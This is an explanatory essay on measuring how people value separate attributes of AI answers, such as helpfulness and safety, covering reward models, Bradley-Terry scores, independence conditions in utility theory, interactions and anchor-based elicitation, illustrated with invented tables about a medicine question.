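# Measuring how much people value each attribute of an AI answer when the attributes interact

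## What is measured, and why attributes are measured separately

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on people's judgements of their answers. A rater, often a paid crowdworker, reads a question with two or more answers and either picks the best one or scores each. The standard way to use these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score that should predict how raters would judge it. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers.

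People who judge AI answers want them to be useful, accurate, harmless and not too long. An answer may do well on some of these attributes and badly on others, and a single score, though convenient, doesn't show which. It is hard to measure how much people value each attribute because the value of one may depend on another. For example, added detail usually improves a safe answer but can make a dangerous one more harmful.

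### Attributes, levels and utility

An attribute is a way in which answers differ that people may value, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or length. A level is a value that an attribute can take in a study. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses four levels of harm, which are none, minor, moderate, and severe harm with large-scale casualties or economic losses. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues had people score some 21,000 answers from 0 to 4 on each of five attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity). A higher level is not necessarily better. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), which has language models score answers on the same five attributes, tells them that complexity and verbosity are descriptions and not targets to maximise.

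The utility of an answer is a number that represents how much a person values the whole answer. Choices between gambles fix the scale. The worst answer under consideration gets 0 and the best gets 100. An answer has utility 40 if the person would be equally happy to get it for certain or to take a gamble with a 40% chance of the best answer and a 60% chance of the worst. The gamble is artificial, but it gives meaning to the distances between the numbers, which a ranking would not. An attribute utility is the part of an answer's utility that belongs to one attribute. Utility can be split this way only if the person's preferences have certain kinds of independence.

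### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models learn from comparisons, and their scores are on a different scale from utility. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that the log-odds of a rater preferring answer *i* to answer *j* equal the difference between their scores. As a probability:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

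Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss.

Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. That constant can differ from one question to the next, so Wang and colleagues warn against comparing Bradley-Terry scores across questions. A score difference describes how predictably raters choose one answer over another, not how much more they value it. If every rater slightly prefers one of two answers, nearly all of them will pick it, and the model will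 give very different scores to two answers of almost equal utility.

### Why keep the attributes apart

A comparison shows which answer a rater prefers, but not why. If a rater picks a safe, detailed answer over a dangerous, vague one, the reason could be its safety or its detail.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers conversed with language models and chose between two replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for help with something and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers then counted as the worse one. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000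 harmlessness comparisons. Reward models trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, so the two sets of judgements carried different information.

The data are old, but researchers still build on them. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, count over 28,000 downloads a month and more than 501 public reward models. Separate questions may also be easier to answer consistently. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the agreement rate among crowdworkers was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when a single judgement covered both.

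Separate values let developers state a trade-off openly. *One Model for All* (2026) describes the usual pipeline as an implicit commitment to a single average preference chosen by the developer. In that pipeline, nobody has to write down how much helpfulness would make up for a given loss of safety. That amount depends on who the raters were, which questions they saw and how the developer mixed the data. When each attribute has its own number, other people can read the numbers and object to them. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) puts the numbers in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".

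Separate values also let developers change the balance between attributes without going back to the raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) starts from a reward with a weight for each item in a rubric, changes one weight while keeping the others fixed, and gets different behaviour with no new preference judgements. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) also tries to avoid retraining. When no model has been trained at the desired weight, it merges the parameters of models trained at the nearest weights below and above. The paper acknowledges that this is a heuristic, with no guarantee that the merged model will behave like one trained at the desired weight.

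Raters may not reward the attributes they think they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how important various attributes were to them and then rated answers from 21 language models. Among answers to the same prompt, each extra standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. This was the strongest association of any feature in the analysis, but the survey had not asked about length. Cautionary phrases had almost no association with ratings (0.05 points), although the same people put the importance of safety at about 80 out of 100. The count of cautionary phrases was probably a poor measure of safety, because it was also nearly unrelated to how safe participants judged the answers to be, so this result doesn't show that they disregarded safety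 when rating.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for the features that explain raters' choices in seven datasets. They extract the features with sparse autoencoders, a kind of neural network that breaks the numerical representation of a text into features a person can interpret, so they don't need to list attributes in advance. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten plain-language concepts accounted for much of the preference signal. Movva and colleagues separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. This matters because a dataset in which all the answers are equally safe can't show how much raters value safety.

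Raters' own explanations are a weaker guide to how much they value each attribute. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) counted keywords in these explanations and linked 49.4% of preferences to correctness and 31.2% to verbosity. These percentages measure how often raters mention an attribute, but a rater could mention length in every comparison without it ever deciding their preference.

### One question, four answers

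Suppose a person asks an AI assistant whether they can take two medicines together, and the combination is dangerous. Answers can differ in helpfulness and harmlessness, with two levels each. Here, an answer is "helpful" if it is thorough and specific enough to act on. It is "harmful" if acting on it could injure the person, and "safe" otherwise. An answer can therefore be both helpful and harmful.

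The unhelpful, harmful answer is just "that should be fine". The helpful, harmful answer also approves the combination, and gives doses and times for taking both medicines. The unhelpful, safe answer declines to discuss medicines and refers the person to a pharmacist. The helpful, safe answer explains the danger, suggests an alternative to ask the pharmacist about, and lists the symptoms that need urgent care.

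Tables A and B give the utilities of these answers for two imaginary people. The numbers are invented.

**Table A**

| | Harmful | Safe | Gain from safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Helpful | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Gain from helpfulness | 10 | 60 | |

**Table B**

| | Harmful | Safe | Gain from safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Helpful | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gain from helpfulness | −20 | +50 | |

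The person in Table A always prefers the more helpful answer, but helpfulness adds 10 points to a harmful answer and 60 to a safe one. For the person in Table B, helpfulness takes 20 points away from a harmful answer and adds 50 to a safe one. This person thinks clear instructions for a dangerous combination are worse than a vague assurance, presumably because someone might follow the instructions.

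Both tables therefore contain an interaction, which means the utility gained by changing one attribute depends on the level of another. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two gains, which is 60 − 10 = 50 in Table A and 50 − (−20) = 70 in Table B. Using the gains from safety instead gives the same result, since in Table A they are 40 and 90, which also differ by 50. If utility were the sum of one number for helpfulness and another for safety, the difference would be zero.

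Both people rank the helpful, safe answer first and prefer either safe answer to either harmful one, so a study that recorded only their favourite answers could not tell them apart. Read as a weighted sum on the same scale, "80% harmless, 20% helpful" would misrepresent them both, because it makes helpfulness worth 20 points whether the answer is safe or harmful. The person in Table A values helpfulness less than that in a harmful answer and far more in a safe one. The person in Table B thinks helpfulness makes a harmful answer worse, yet the weighted sum would reward the model for adding it.

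In the tables, the value of an attribute depends on another attribute of the same answer. It can also depend on the request, but keeping to one question leaves that out. Chen and colleagues found that length counted for more when the prompt was longer and when the conversation was about a controversial topic.

### Trade-off, correlation and interaction

People often say that helpfulness and harmlessness are "in tension". They may be describing a model, a dataset or what somebody values, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about another.

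A trade-off is a limit on what a model can produce. Past some point, it can't become more helpful without becoming less safe. *From Constitutions to Control* reports a case in which a higher weight on helpfulness made a model's answers both more helpful and more harmful. A better model may ease the limit without any change in what people value. Reward models face a similar limit in what they can learn, and Bai and colleagues found that larger models eased it. They trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters on a mixture of their two kinds of comparison. The larger ones did better on both kinds and depended much less on the proportions of the mixture. The judgements were the same throughout, so part of the tension must have come from the smaller models. Tanwar and Atanasova found that reward models trained on both attributes often did worse than those trained on only one, but they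 used GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of small models, for which Bai and colleagues' 2022 results would suggest such a problem.

A correlation describes which levels occur together in a particular set of answers. In Wang and colleagues' data, helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.943 with correctness and only 0.06 with verbosity. The correlation with verbosity had been 0.26 in the predecessor dataset, and the researchers took the drop as a sign that verbosity now influenced raters less. They may be right, but the newer dataset also had different prompts, stronger models and answers three times as long on average. Any of these could change a correlation even if raters' preferences stayed the same.

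A conflict between two attributes doesn't establish that they interact, because an interaction is a fact about what a person values. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* sorts pairs of answers by whether two objectives conflict. In the medicine example, the detailed harmful answer and the refusal are a conflicting pair, since the first is more helpful and the second is safer. The people in Tables A and B both choose the refusal. A third person, who always values helpfulness at 40 points and safety at 60, would also choose it, even though this person's preferences contain no interaction.

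Suppose this third person uses a model that can write the detailed harmful answer or the refusal, but doesn't know enough about medicines to write the helpful, safe answer. Researchers write 25 answers of each of the four kinds by hand and collect ratings on them. Helpfulness and safety are uncorrelated in that set, and they don't interact in what the person values, but the model still can't provide one without giving up the other.

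If the same person now has a model that can write any of the four answers on request, there is no trade-off. The answers for rating come from a mixture of an old system and a new one. Of 100 answers, 40 are helpful and safe, 40 are unhelpful and harmful, 10 are helpful but harmful, and 10 are unhelpful but safe. The correlation of 0.6 between helpfulness and safety comes entirely from the choice of systems.

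The final case keeps the capable model but returns to the balanced set of 25 each and replaces the third person with either of the first two. Even though the model can write every answer and the data contain no correlation, the value of helpfulness still depends on whether the answer is safe. It is 10 or 60 points for the person in Table A, and −20 or 50 for the person in Table B.

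## When attribute utilities can be separated

Measuring the utility of an answer would take far less work if it were a sum of attribute utilities, which is called an additive model. Wang and colleagues' raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes, so there are 3,125 possible combinations of scores. An additive model needs only 20 numbers, one for each level above the lowest on each attribute. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, describe additive models as by far the most common in practice.

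The convenience of adding attribute utilities is not evidence that people's preferences fit a sum. In *Utility Theory*, Fishburn (1968) treated additivity as a simplifying assumption whose credibility researchers should test in each setting. He contrasted it with rules such as transitivity (if you like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, you shouldn't prefer A to C), which can seem like common sense.

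Whether an answer's utility can be written as a sum of attribute utilities depends on how independent the attributes are in the person's preferences. Some kinds of independence are stronger than others. Here, *u(x, y)* is the utility of an answer with helpfulness *x* and safety *y*.

### Preferential independence

Helpfulness is preferentially independent of safety if the person ranks the levels of helpfulness in the same order at every level of safety. For any two levels of helpfulness *x* and *x′*, and any two levels of safety *y* and *y′*:

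$$u(x,y)\ge u(x',y)\ \Longrightarrow\ u(x,y')\ge u(x',y')$$

The person in Table A always prefers the more helpful answer, so helpfulness is preferentially independent of safety. Safety is also preferentially independent of helpfulness, because they prefer safe answers to harmful ones at both levels of helpfulness.

In Table B, helpfulness is not preferentially independent of safety, because the person prefers the helpful answer only when both answers are safe. Preferential independence can hold in one direction without holding in the other. Safety is still preferentially independent of helpfulness here, because the person prefers the safe answer in both rows.

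If this condition fails, the better level of helpfulness depends on how safe the answer is, so a scale from "worst" to "best" helpfulness is wrong for some answers. When the condition holds, a researcher can find out which level is better without mentioning safety, but still has to specify safety to measure how much better it is.

### Utility independence

Helpfulness is utility independent of safety if the person's preferences between gambles on helpfulness are the same at every fixed level of safety. The utilities at one level of safety must then be a stretched and shifted copy of the utilities at any other. With *y*₀ as the reference level of safety:

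$$u(x,y)=a(y)+b(y)\,u(x,y_0),\qquad b(y)>0$$

Table A passes the test. If harmful is the reference level and *u* is the utility of a harmful answer, the matching safe answer has utility 40 + 6*u*, so 0 becomes 40 and 10 becomes 100. Table B fails because the only formula that fits is 100 − 2.5*u*, and its negative multiplier reverses the order of the utilities.

Table A could hardly have failed the condition, though, because helpfulness has only two levels. A gamble on helpfulness is then just a chance of getting the helpful answer, and anyone who prefers that answer wants the chance to be as large as possible. The condition is stricter than preferential independence only when there are three or more levels.

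Suppose Table A had a middle row for partly helpful answers, with utility 5 if harmful and 70 if safe. In both columns, the partly helpful answer would be worth as much as an even chance of the helpful or the unhelpful one, so utility independence would hold. If the 5 were an 8 instead, the partly helpful answer would be worth an 80% chance of the helpful one among harmful answers, but still a 50% chance among safe answers. Utility independence would then fail, but preferential independence would still hold because the order of the levels wouldn't change.

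When utility independence holds, a researcher can measure the spacing of an attribute's levels once, at any convenient reference level. The attribute's weight can still change, as it does between the two columns of Table A. If each attribute is utility independent of the other, the researcher can still calculate an answer's utility from separately measured attribute utilities, but the formula needs a product term as well as a sum.

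### Additive independence and the gamble test

An answer's utility can be written as a sum of separate attribute utilities only if the attributes are additively independent. Braziunas and Boutilier define this to mean that a person is indifferent between any two gambles if each level of each attribute is as likely in one as in the other, even if the gambles combine the levels differently.

One coin toss gives the helpful, safe answer on heads and the unhelpful, harmful one on tails. Another gives the helpful, harmful answer on heads and the unhelpful, safe one on tails. Both offer a 50% chance of a helpful answer and a 50% chance of a safe one. However, the person in Table A values the first at (100 + 0)/2 = 50 and the second at (10 + 40)/2 = 25, so additive independence fails.

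In Table A, the gap of 25 between the tosses is half the interaction of 50. The gap is half the interaction in any two-by-two table, because both are calculated by comparing the same two diagonals. In Table B, the tosses are worth 60 and 25, and the gap of 35 is half the interaction of 70. A person who always values helpfulness at 40 and safety at 60 would value both tosses at 50 and pass the test.

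It takes two lines to show that passing the test everywhere means utility is a sum. Let *x*₀ and *y*₀ be the lowest levels. Indifference between the two tosses means:

$$\tfrac12u(x,y)+\tfrac12u(x_0,y_0)=\tfrac12u(x,y_0)+\tfrac12u(x_0,y)$$

Set *u*(*x*₀, *y*₀) to 0 and double both sides:

$$u(x,y)=u(x,y_0)+u(x_0,y)$$

The first term on the right depends only on helpfulness and the second only on safety. Conversely, if utility is a sum of this kind, a gamble's average utility is the sum of the average utilities from each attribute, so it does not depend on how the attribute levels are paired.

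Fishburn's *A Study of Independence in Multivariate Utility Theory* (1969) analysed conditions of this kind for preferences over probability distributions. The standard textbook on the subject, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, explains that additive independence implies utility independence, which implies preferential independence, and that neither implication holds in reverse. Keeney and Raiffa also show that if each attribute is utility independent of the other, comparing one pair of coin-toss gambles is enough to determine whether utility is additive, provided the person cares about the differences between the attribute levels tested.

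The direction of a failure also shows how the attributes interact. The person in Table A prefers the toss that pairs good with good, so the attributes are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is present. Someone who preferred the other toss would be treating them as substitutes. A clear warning and a referral to a pharmacist might be substitutes if either one would keep the person safe and having both adds little.

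The test assumes that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and in experiments they often don't. Fishburn reported that most of the utility theories psychologists had tested were not especially good at predicting choices. A cautious person might give the worse outcome of a coin toss 60% of the weight. If their attribute utilities were 40 and 60, they would value the first toss at 40 and the second at 48, and they would fail the test even though their utilities for the attributes add. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence of an interaction if the person handles gambles on a single attribute consistently.

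### What a ranking can reveal

Additive conjoint measurement looks for a sum without using gambles. It uses only a person's ranking of whole answers, and tests whether there are scores *f(x)* for an answer's helpfulness *x* and *g(y)* for its safety *y* such that *f(x)* + *g(y)* puts the answers in the same order. The economist Gérard Debreu, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, republished 2013), and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce with the statistician John Tukey, in 1964, arrived at the method independently.

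If the attributes add up, a ranking can show how far apart two levels of one attribute are, using a step on another attribute as the unit. Suppose safety has a borderline level between harmful and safe, and an answer can be as vague or as detailed as we like. We compare a vague, borderline answer with harmful answers that have more and more detail, until the person can't choose between the two. The extra detail is then worth as much as the step from harmful to borderline. Next, we start with a borderline answer at the new level of detail and find the further increase that is worth the same amount. Repeating this divides detail into steps of equal value.

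This works only if the levels are fine enough for the person to reach indifference and a finite number of equal steps can cover any distance. Someone who would give up no safety for any amount of detail never reaches indifference, so the equal steps can't be constructed. When both conditions hold, the ranking determines both scales except for the choice of zero and unit.

The utilities of the attributes must also add up to the utility of the whole answer. The main test of this is double cancellation, which requires three levels of each attribute. Table C shows an invented person's ranking of nine answers, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

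**Table C**

| | Harmful | Borderline | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Partly detailed | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Detailed | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Ranks rise along every row and down every column, so preferential independence holds in both directions. Now try to explain the ranking by a sum. The person ranks the partly detailed, harmful answer (3) above the vague, borderline one (2). In a sum, the step from vague to partly detailed must therefore be worth more than the step from harmful to borderline. They also rank the detailed, borderline answer (8) above the partly detailed, safe one (7), so the step from partly detailed to detailed must be worth more than the step from borderline to safe. Put the steps together:

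$$f(\text{detailed})-f(\text{vague})>g(\text{safe})-g(\text{harmful})$$

The detailed, harmful answer should then beat the vague, safe one, but the person ranks them 4 and 6. No choice of numbers can repair this. Double cancellation is the requirement that such a conclusion always follow from the two comparisons behind it. (The name comes from adding the two inequalities, which makes the middle levels cancel.)

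If those two answers swapped places, we could reproduce all nine ranks by adding a score for detail to a score for safety, using 0, 3 and 6 for the levels of detail and 0, 2 and 4 for the levels of safety.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. There are 42 ways to rank nine such answers without ties so that more detail and more safety are always better, and 36 of them fit a sum of one utility for detail and one for safety. A ranking picked at random from the 42 would therefore pass 86% of the time. Using more levels of each attribute makes the test harder to pass by chance.

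A study that classes answers only as helpful or unhelpful and safe or harmful can't use rankings to test whether the attributes add up, except by catching reversals like the one in Table B. Suppose a person prefers helpful to unhelpful answers whether or not they are safe, and safe to harmful answers whether or not they are helpful. Their ranking then depends only on how they compare the safe but unhelpful answer with the helpful but harmful one, and a sum can fit any result. If they prefer the safe answer, safety gets 2 points and helpfulness gets 1. If they prefer the helpful answer, the points are reversed, and if they are indifferent, each attribute gets 1 point.

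Attribute utilities are easier to separate when there is a third attribute. Debreu proved that they can be separated if preferences are continuous, at least three attributes matter to the person, and every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest. For helpfulness, safety and length, this requires, among other things, that the extra length a person would accept for more help not depend on how safe the answer is. A researcher can ask about that directly. Continuity is harder to check with only a few levels. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) generalised Debreu's theorem and argued that the algebraic approach, which includes Luce and Tukey's work, is preferable to the topological one.

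### Interactions that depend on the scale

The ranking in Table A can be represented by adding a separate utility for each attribute, even though the utilities in the table contain an interaction. Replacing 0, 10, 40 and 100 with 0, 1, 2 and 3 keeps the order and removes the interaction, because helpfulness then adds 1 in both columns and safety adds 2 in both rows.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, brought this problem to the attention of experimental psychologists, who usually measure one thing (such as the chance of recalling a word) to learn about another (such as how much is in memory). Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate it with a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so there is an interaction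 when the drive is measured in minutes but not when it is measured in km/h.

An interaction is called removable if a monotone rescaling, which changes the numbers but keeps their order, can eliminate it. The interaction in Table B is not removable. The unhelpful answer ranks higher when both answers are harmful, and the helpful one ranks higher when both are safe. Any monotone rescaling preserves these rankings, so the gain from helpfulness stays negative for harmful answers and positive for safe ones. The two gains would have to be equal for the interaction to disappear.

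A non-removable interaction appears on a graph as lines that cross, but it may take two graphs to see it, one with each attribute on the horizontal axis. When Table B is graphed with safety on the horizontal axis, the line for helpful answers rises from 0 to 100 and the line for unhelpful answers rises from 20 to 50, so they cross. With helpfulness on the horizontal axis, the line for safe answers rises from 50 to 100 and the line for harmful answers falls from 20 to 0, so they don't cross.

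The in-between cases are those where one attribute makes no difference at some level of the other. For example, a person might give both harmful answers 0 and the safe ones 40 and 100. Strictly, no rescaling can remove this interaction, because rescaling keeps equal numbers equal. Wagenmakers and colleagues class it as borderline because a study would have to establish that the two utilities are equal, and failing to find a difference doesn't do that. This mistake is easy to make with ratings of AI answers, because a rater who gives 0 out of 4 to both harmful answers may think them equally bad, or may think one is worse but have no lower score to give.

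Researchers often overlook the distinction between removable and non-removable interactions. When Wagenmakers and colleagues asked 100 people, mostly psychology students and staff, to interpret graphs of invented experiments, only four recognised the removable interaction as removable. Wagenmakers and colleagues also classed four of 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* as non-removable.

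As *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* points out, a monotone rescaling can also turn additive effects into an interaction. A claim that helpfulness and safety don't interact therefore needs to specify a scale, just as a claim that they do interact does, unless one of the attributes has no effect.

### Which scale to use

The interaction in Table A is real, not a product of arbitrary numbers, because gambles determine the utilities. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) classes this kind of utility as an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The only changes such a scale allows are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, and neither can turn an interaction of 50 into zero. If the scale ran from 0 to 1, the interaction would be 0.5.

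The scale type also determines which statements about the tables make sense. For the person in Table A, helpfulness is worth six times as much in a safe answer as in a harmful one (60 against 10), and that ratio holds on every permitted version of the scale. But calling the helpful, safe answer ten times as good as the helpful, harmful one would be meaningless, because the 100 and the 10 both depend on where zero is.

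Debreu showed that numbers with meaningful distances can come from choices between gambles, from how often a person makes each choice, or from preferences over independent attributes. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) likewise has separate chapters for sums that only have to reproduce a ranking and sums that have to give the right average over uncertain outcomes. The scales don't have to agree. In Table A, a sum fits the ranking but not the gamble utilities.

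The Bradley-Terry model derives scores from the log-odds of a person's choices. Suppose the person in Table A, asked many times, picks the more helpful answer 73% of the time, whether both answers are harmful or both are safe. The log-odds are about 1 in each case, so the scores contain no interaction, although the utilities contain one of 50. The opposite can also happen. Someone who values helpfulness at 40 points in both cases might pick the more helpful answer 95% of the time when both answers are safe but only 73% when both are harmful, because the danger distracts them from comparing details. Their scores would contain an interaction of about 2, although their utilities contain none.

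Two attributes can be additive in log-odds but interact in win percentages. Suppose helpfulness adds 1 to an answer's Bradley-Terry score and safety adds 2, so the four possible answers score 0, 1, 2 and 3. Against an opponent that scores 0, they win 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% of the time. Helpfulness then adds 23 percentage points to a harmful answer's win rate but 7 to a safe one's. Psychologists meet the same problem with yes-or-no judgements, as *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* illustrates, and *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists categorical outcomes and bounded rating scales among the measures on which interactions can appear or disappear. Win rates and 0-to-4 ratings, the usual measures in AI evaluation, belong on that list.

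### Are rankings enough?

One could object that the scale doesn't matter, because people want the best answer and a ranking is enough to identify it. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 put the answers in the same order as the person's utilities of 0, 10, 40 and 100. One can even describe the person in Table A as someone who adds up points for helpfulness and safety and likes risk, since successive points are worth 10, 30 and 60 units of utility. No choices among these four answers, with or without gambles, could distinguish that description from an interaction.

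The objection holds whenever the choice is between known answers. A system that writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score uses only the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves that order selects the same answer.

Training is different, because it raises the average score of answers that come out partly by chance. Suppose a model isn't sure whether the two medicines are dangerous together. It can decline to discuss them, which gives the unhelpful, safe answer. Or it can attempt a full answer, which will be helpful and safe if it recognises the danger and helpful but harmful if it doesn't. Let *p* be the chance that it recognises the danger. By the utilities in Table A, attempting is better when:

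$$100p+10(1-p)>40$$

This is true when *p* is above 1/3. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 rank the four answers in the same order, but with those scores *p* has to be above 1/2. If *p* is 40%, the person would want the model to try, but training on those scores would teach it to decline.

Reward models usually supply Bradley-Terry scores for this average, and these needn't match the utilities any better. Suppose raters pick the more helpful answer 73% of the time when safety is equal, and the safer answer 99.97% of the time when helpfulness is equal. The scores are then 0, 1, 8 and 9, in the same order as before, and the model should attempt an answer only if its chance of recognising the danger is above 7/8. That threshold reflects how rarely raters disagree about safety, which doesn't show how much safety matters to them.

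## Anchor levels: measuring one attribute at a time

Researchers can use gambles to measure utilities without asking about every possible answer. They measure each attribute separately between two anchor levels, usually its worst and its best, while holding the other attributes fixed. They then ask a few questions about whole answers to put all the attributes on one scale. Braziunas and Boutilier describe the method for cases where an answer's utility is the sum of its attributes' utilities.

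### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to measure how much helpfulness and safety matter to the person who always values them at 40 and 60 points. Helpfulness now has three levels (unhelpful, partly helpful and helpful), and safety still has two.

The researcher first chooses the anchors, unhelpful and helpful for one attribute and harmful and safe for the other. This choice already assumes preferential independence, so it would not work for helpfulness in Table B.

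Next comes the middle level. The researcher holds safety at a reference level, say "safe", and offers a choice. The person can have a partly helpful answer for certain, or a gamble that gives the helpful answer with probability *p* and the unhelpful one otherwise. They take the gamble when *p* is close to 1 and the certain answer when *p* is close to 0. Somewhere in between they are indifferent, and that probability is the local value of "partly helpful". The anchors themselves have local values of 0 and 1. If the person is indifferent at 70%, then:

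$$v(\text{partly helpful})=0.7\times1+0.3\times0=0.7$$

This is a standard gamble. An attribute with more levels needs one gamble for each level between the anchors, and the results make up its local value curve. Safety has no level between its anchors here, so it needs no gamble at this stage.

Local values are not comparable between attributes. "Helpful" and "safe" both have a local value of 1 because each is the best level of its own attribute. To compare them, the researcher takes the unhelpful, harmful answer as a reference and improves one attribute at a time. The person chooses between getting the helpful, harmful answer for certain and taking a gamble that gives either the best or the worst answer. They are indifferent when the gamble has a 40% chance of giving the best answer, so helpfulness has a scaling constant of 40. Asking the same question about the unhelpful, safe answer gives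 safety a constant of 60.

With the worst answer as the reference and its utility set to 0, the utility of any answer **x** is the sum, over its attributes, of the scaling constant *λ* times the local value *v*:

$$u(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i \lambda_i\,v_i(x_i)$$

A partly helpful, safe answer therefore has utility 40 × 0.7 + 60 × 1 = 88, although the researcher never asked about it.

Using the same 0.7 for safe and harmful answers requires only utility independence, but adding the two products requires additive independence.

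### How many questions it takes

For an attribute with *k* levels, the procedure takes *k* − 2 local gambles and one gamble on a whole answer. Wang and colleagues' five attributes have five levels each, so they would take 15 local gambles and 5 on whole answers, or 20 in all. Valuing all 3,125 combinations of levels directly would take 3,123 gambles, because the best and worst answers already have utilities of 100 and 0.

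Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, allow any answer to be the reference, not just the worst one, and suggest a familiar one, such as the option the person already has. For an AI assistant, that could be the kind of answer it usually gives. The scaling constant is then the utility with the attribute at its best minus the utility with it at its worst, while everything else stays at the reference. Measuring it can take two whole-answer questions per attribute instead of one.

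The local questions are also easier to answer because a local gamble varies only one attribute. Braziunas and Boutilier cite evidence that people struggle to compare options on more than five or six attributes at once.

Few people can name the exact probability at which they become indifferent. Braziunas and Boutilier therefore prefer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person would take the certain answer over a 50% gamble. A yes puts the value at 0.5 or above, and the next question can try 75%. Seven questions narrow the value to within 0.01 if the person makes no mistakes, but 20 values would then take 140 questions. Researchers can often stop much sooner, because rough utilities are enough to identify the best option. Braziunas and Boutilier also extend anchors to small groups of attributes that interact.

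### Swing weights and trade-offs

Swing weighting replaces the gambles on whole answers with ratings. The person imagines an answer with every attribute at its worst and picks the attribute they would most like to move to its best. They give that move, called a swing, 100 points and rate the other swings against it. Someone who values safety at 60 and helpfulness at 40 would give the safety swing 100 points and the helpfulness swing about 67. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 60% and 40%.

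A swing question specifies how much safety a person would gain or lose, unlike "How important is safety?" In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) describe swing questions as a refinement meant to make people take the size of the change into account.

Swing weights are easier to collect than gambles, but they measure how strongly a person feels about each improvement, not what risks they would take to get it. These can differ, so a researcher who uses swing weights to decide how often a model should risk a harmful answer has to assume that strength of feeling matches willingness to take risks.

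The trade-off procedure also avoids gambles. The person sees one option with a single attribute at its best and the rest at their worst. In a second option, they improve a different attribute from its worst level until the two options seem equally good. This measures the value of the first attribute in terms of the second. The procedure works for rents and distances, which people can adjust in small steps, but would be harder to use for the harmfulness of an answer.

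The choice of yardstick can affect the result. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people weigh rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops for an imaginary apartment. The weight of each person's most important attribute averaged 0.592 when that attribute was the yardstick and 0.553 when the least important one was. The same change of yardstick raised the middle attribute's average weight from 0.272 to 0.331. When the most important attribute was the yardstick, people adjusted it upwards. When the least important one was, they instead raised the other attribute until the improvement matched the value of the yardstick's full range. Sun and colleagues suggest that people start from the worst level of whichever attribute they are adjusting and stop too soon, which makes a small improvement in it seem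 to be worth more than it is. Fitting one set of weights to the judgements from both yardsticks gave intermediate weights for the most important and middle attributes.

### Anchors for AI answers

To apply the procedure to AI answers, researchers would have to write anchor answers for raters to read. The four answers about the two medicines would be enough for one question and two attributes. The gambles are somewhat realistic, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. A researcher could ask whether a rater would rather have an assistant that always sends them to a pharmacist or one that gives the helpful, safe answer 60 times in 100 and the unhelpful, harmful answer the other 40 times.

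Some anchor answers are almost impossible to write. If the reference is the worst answer on Wang and colleagues' five attributes, measuring the scaling constant for helpfulness requires an answer that scores 4 for helpfulness but 0 for correctness and coherence. In their data, helpfulness and correctness almost always rise together. If the reference is the best answer, each anchor answer has only one defect, which makes it easier to write, but raters might still let that defect affect how they judge the other attributes.

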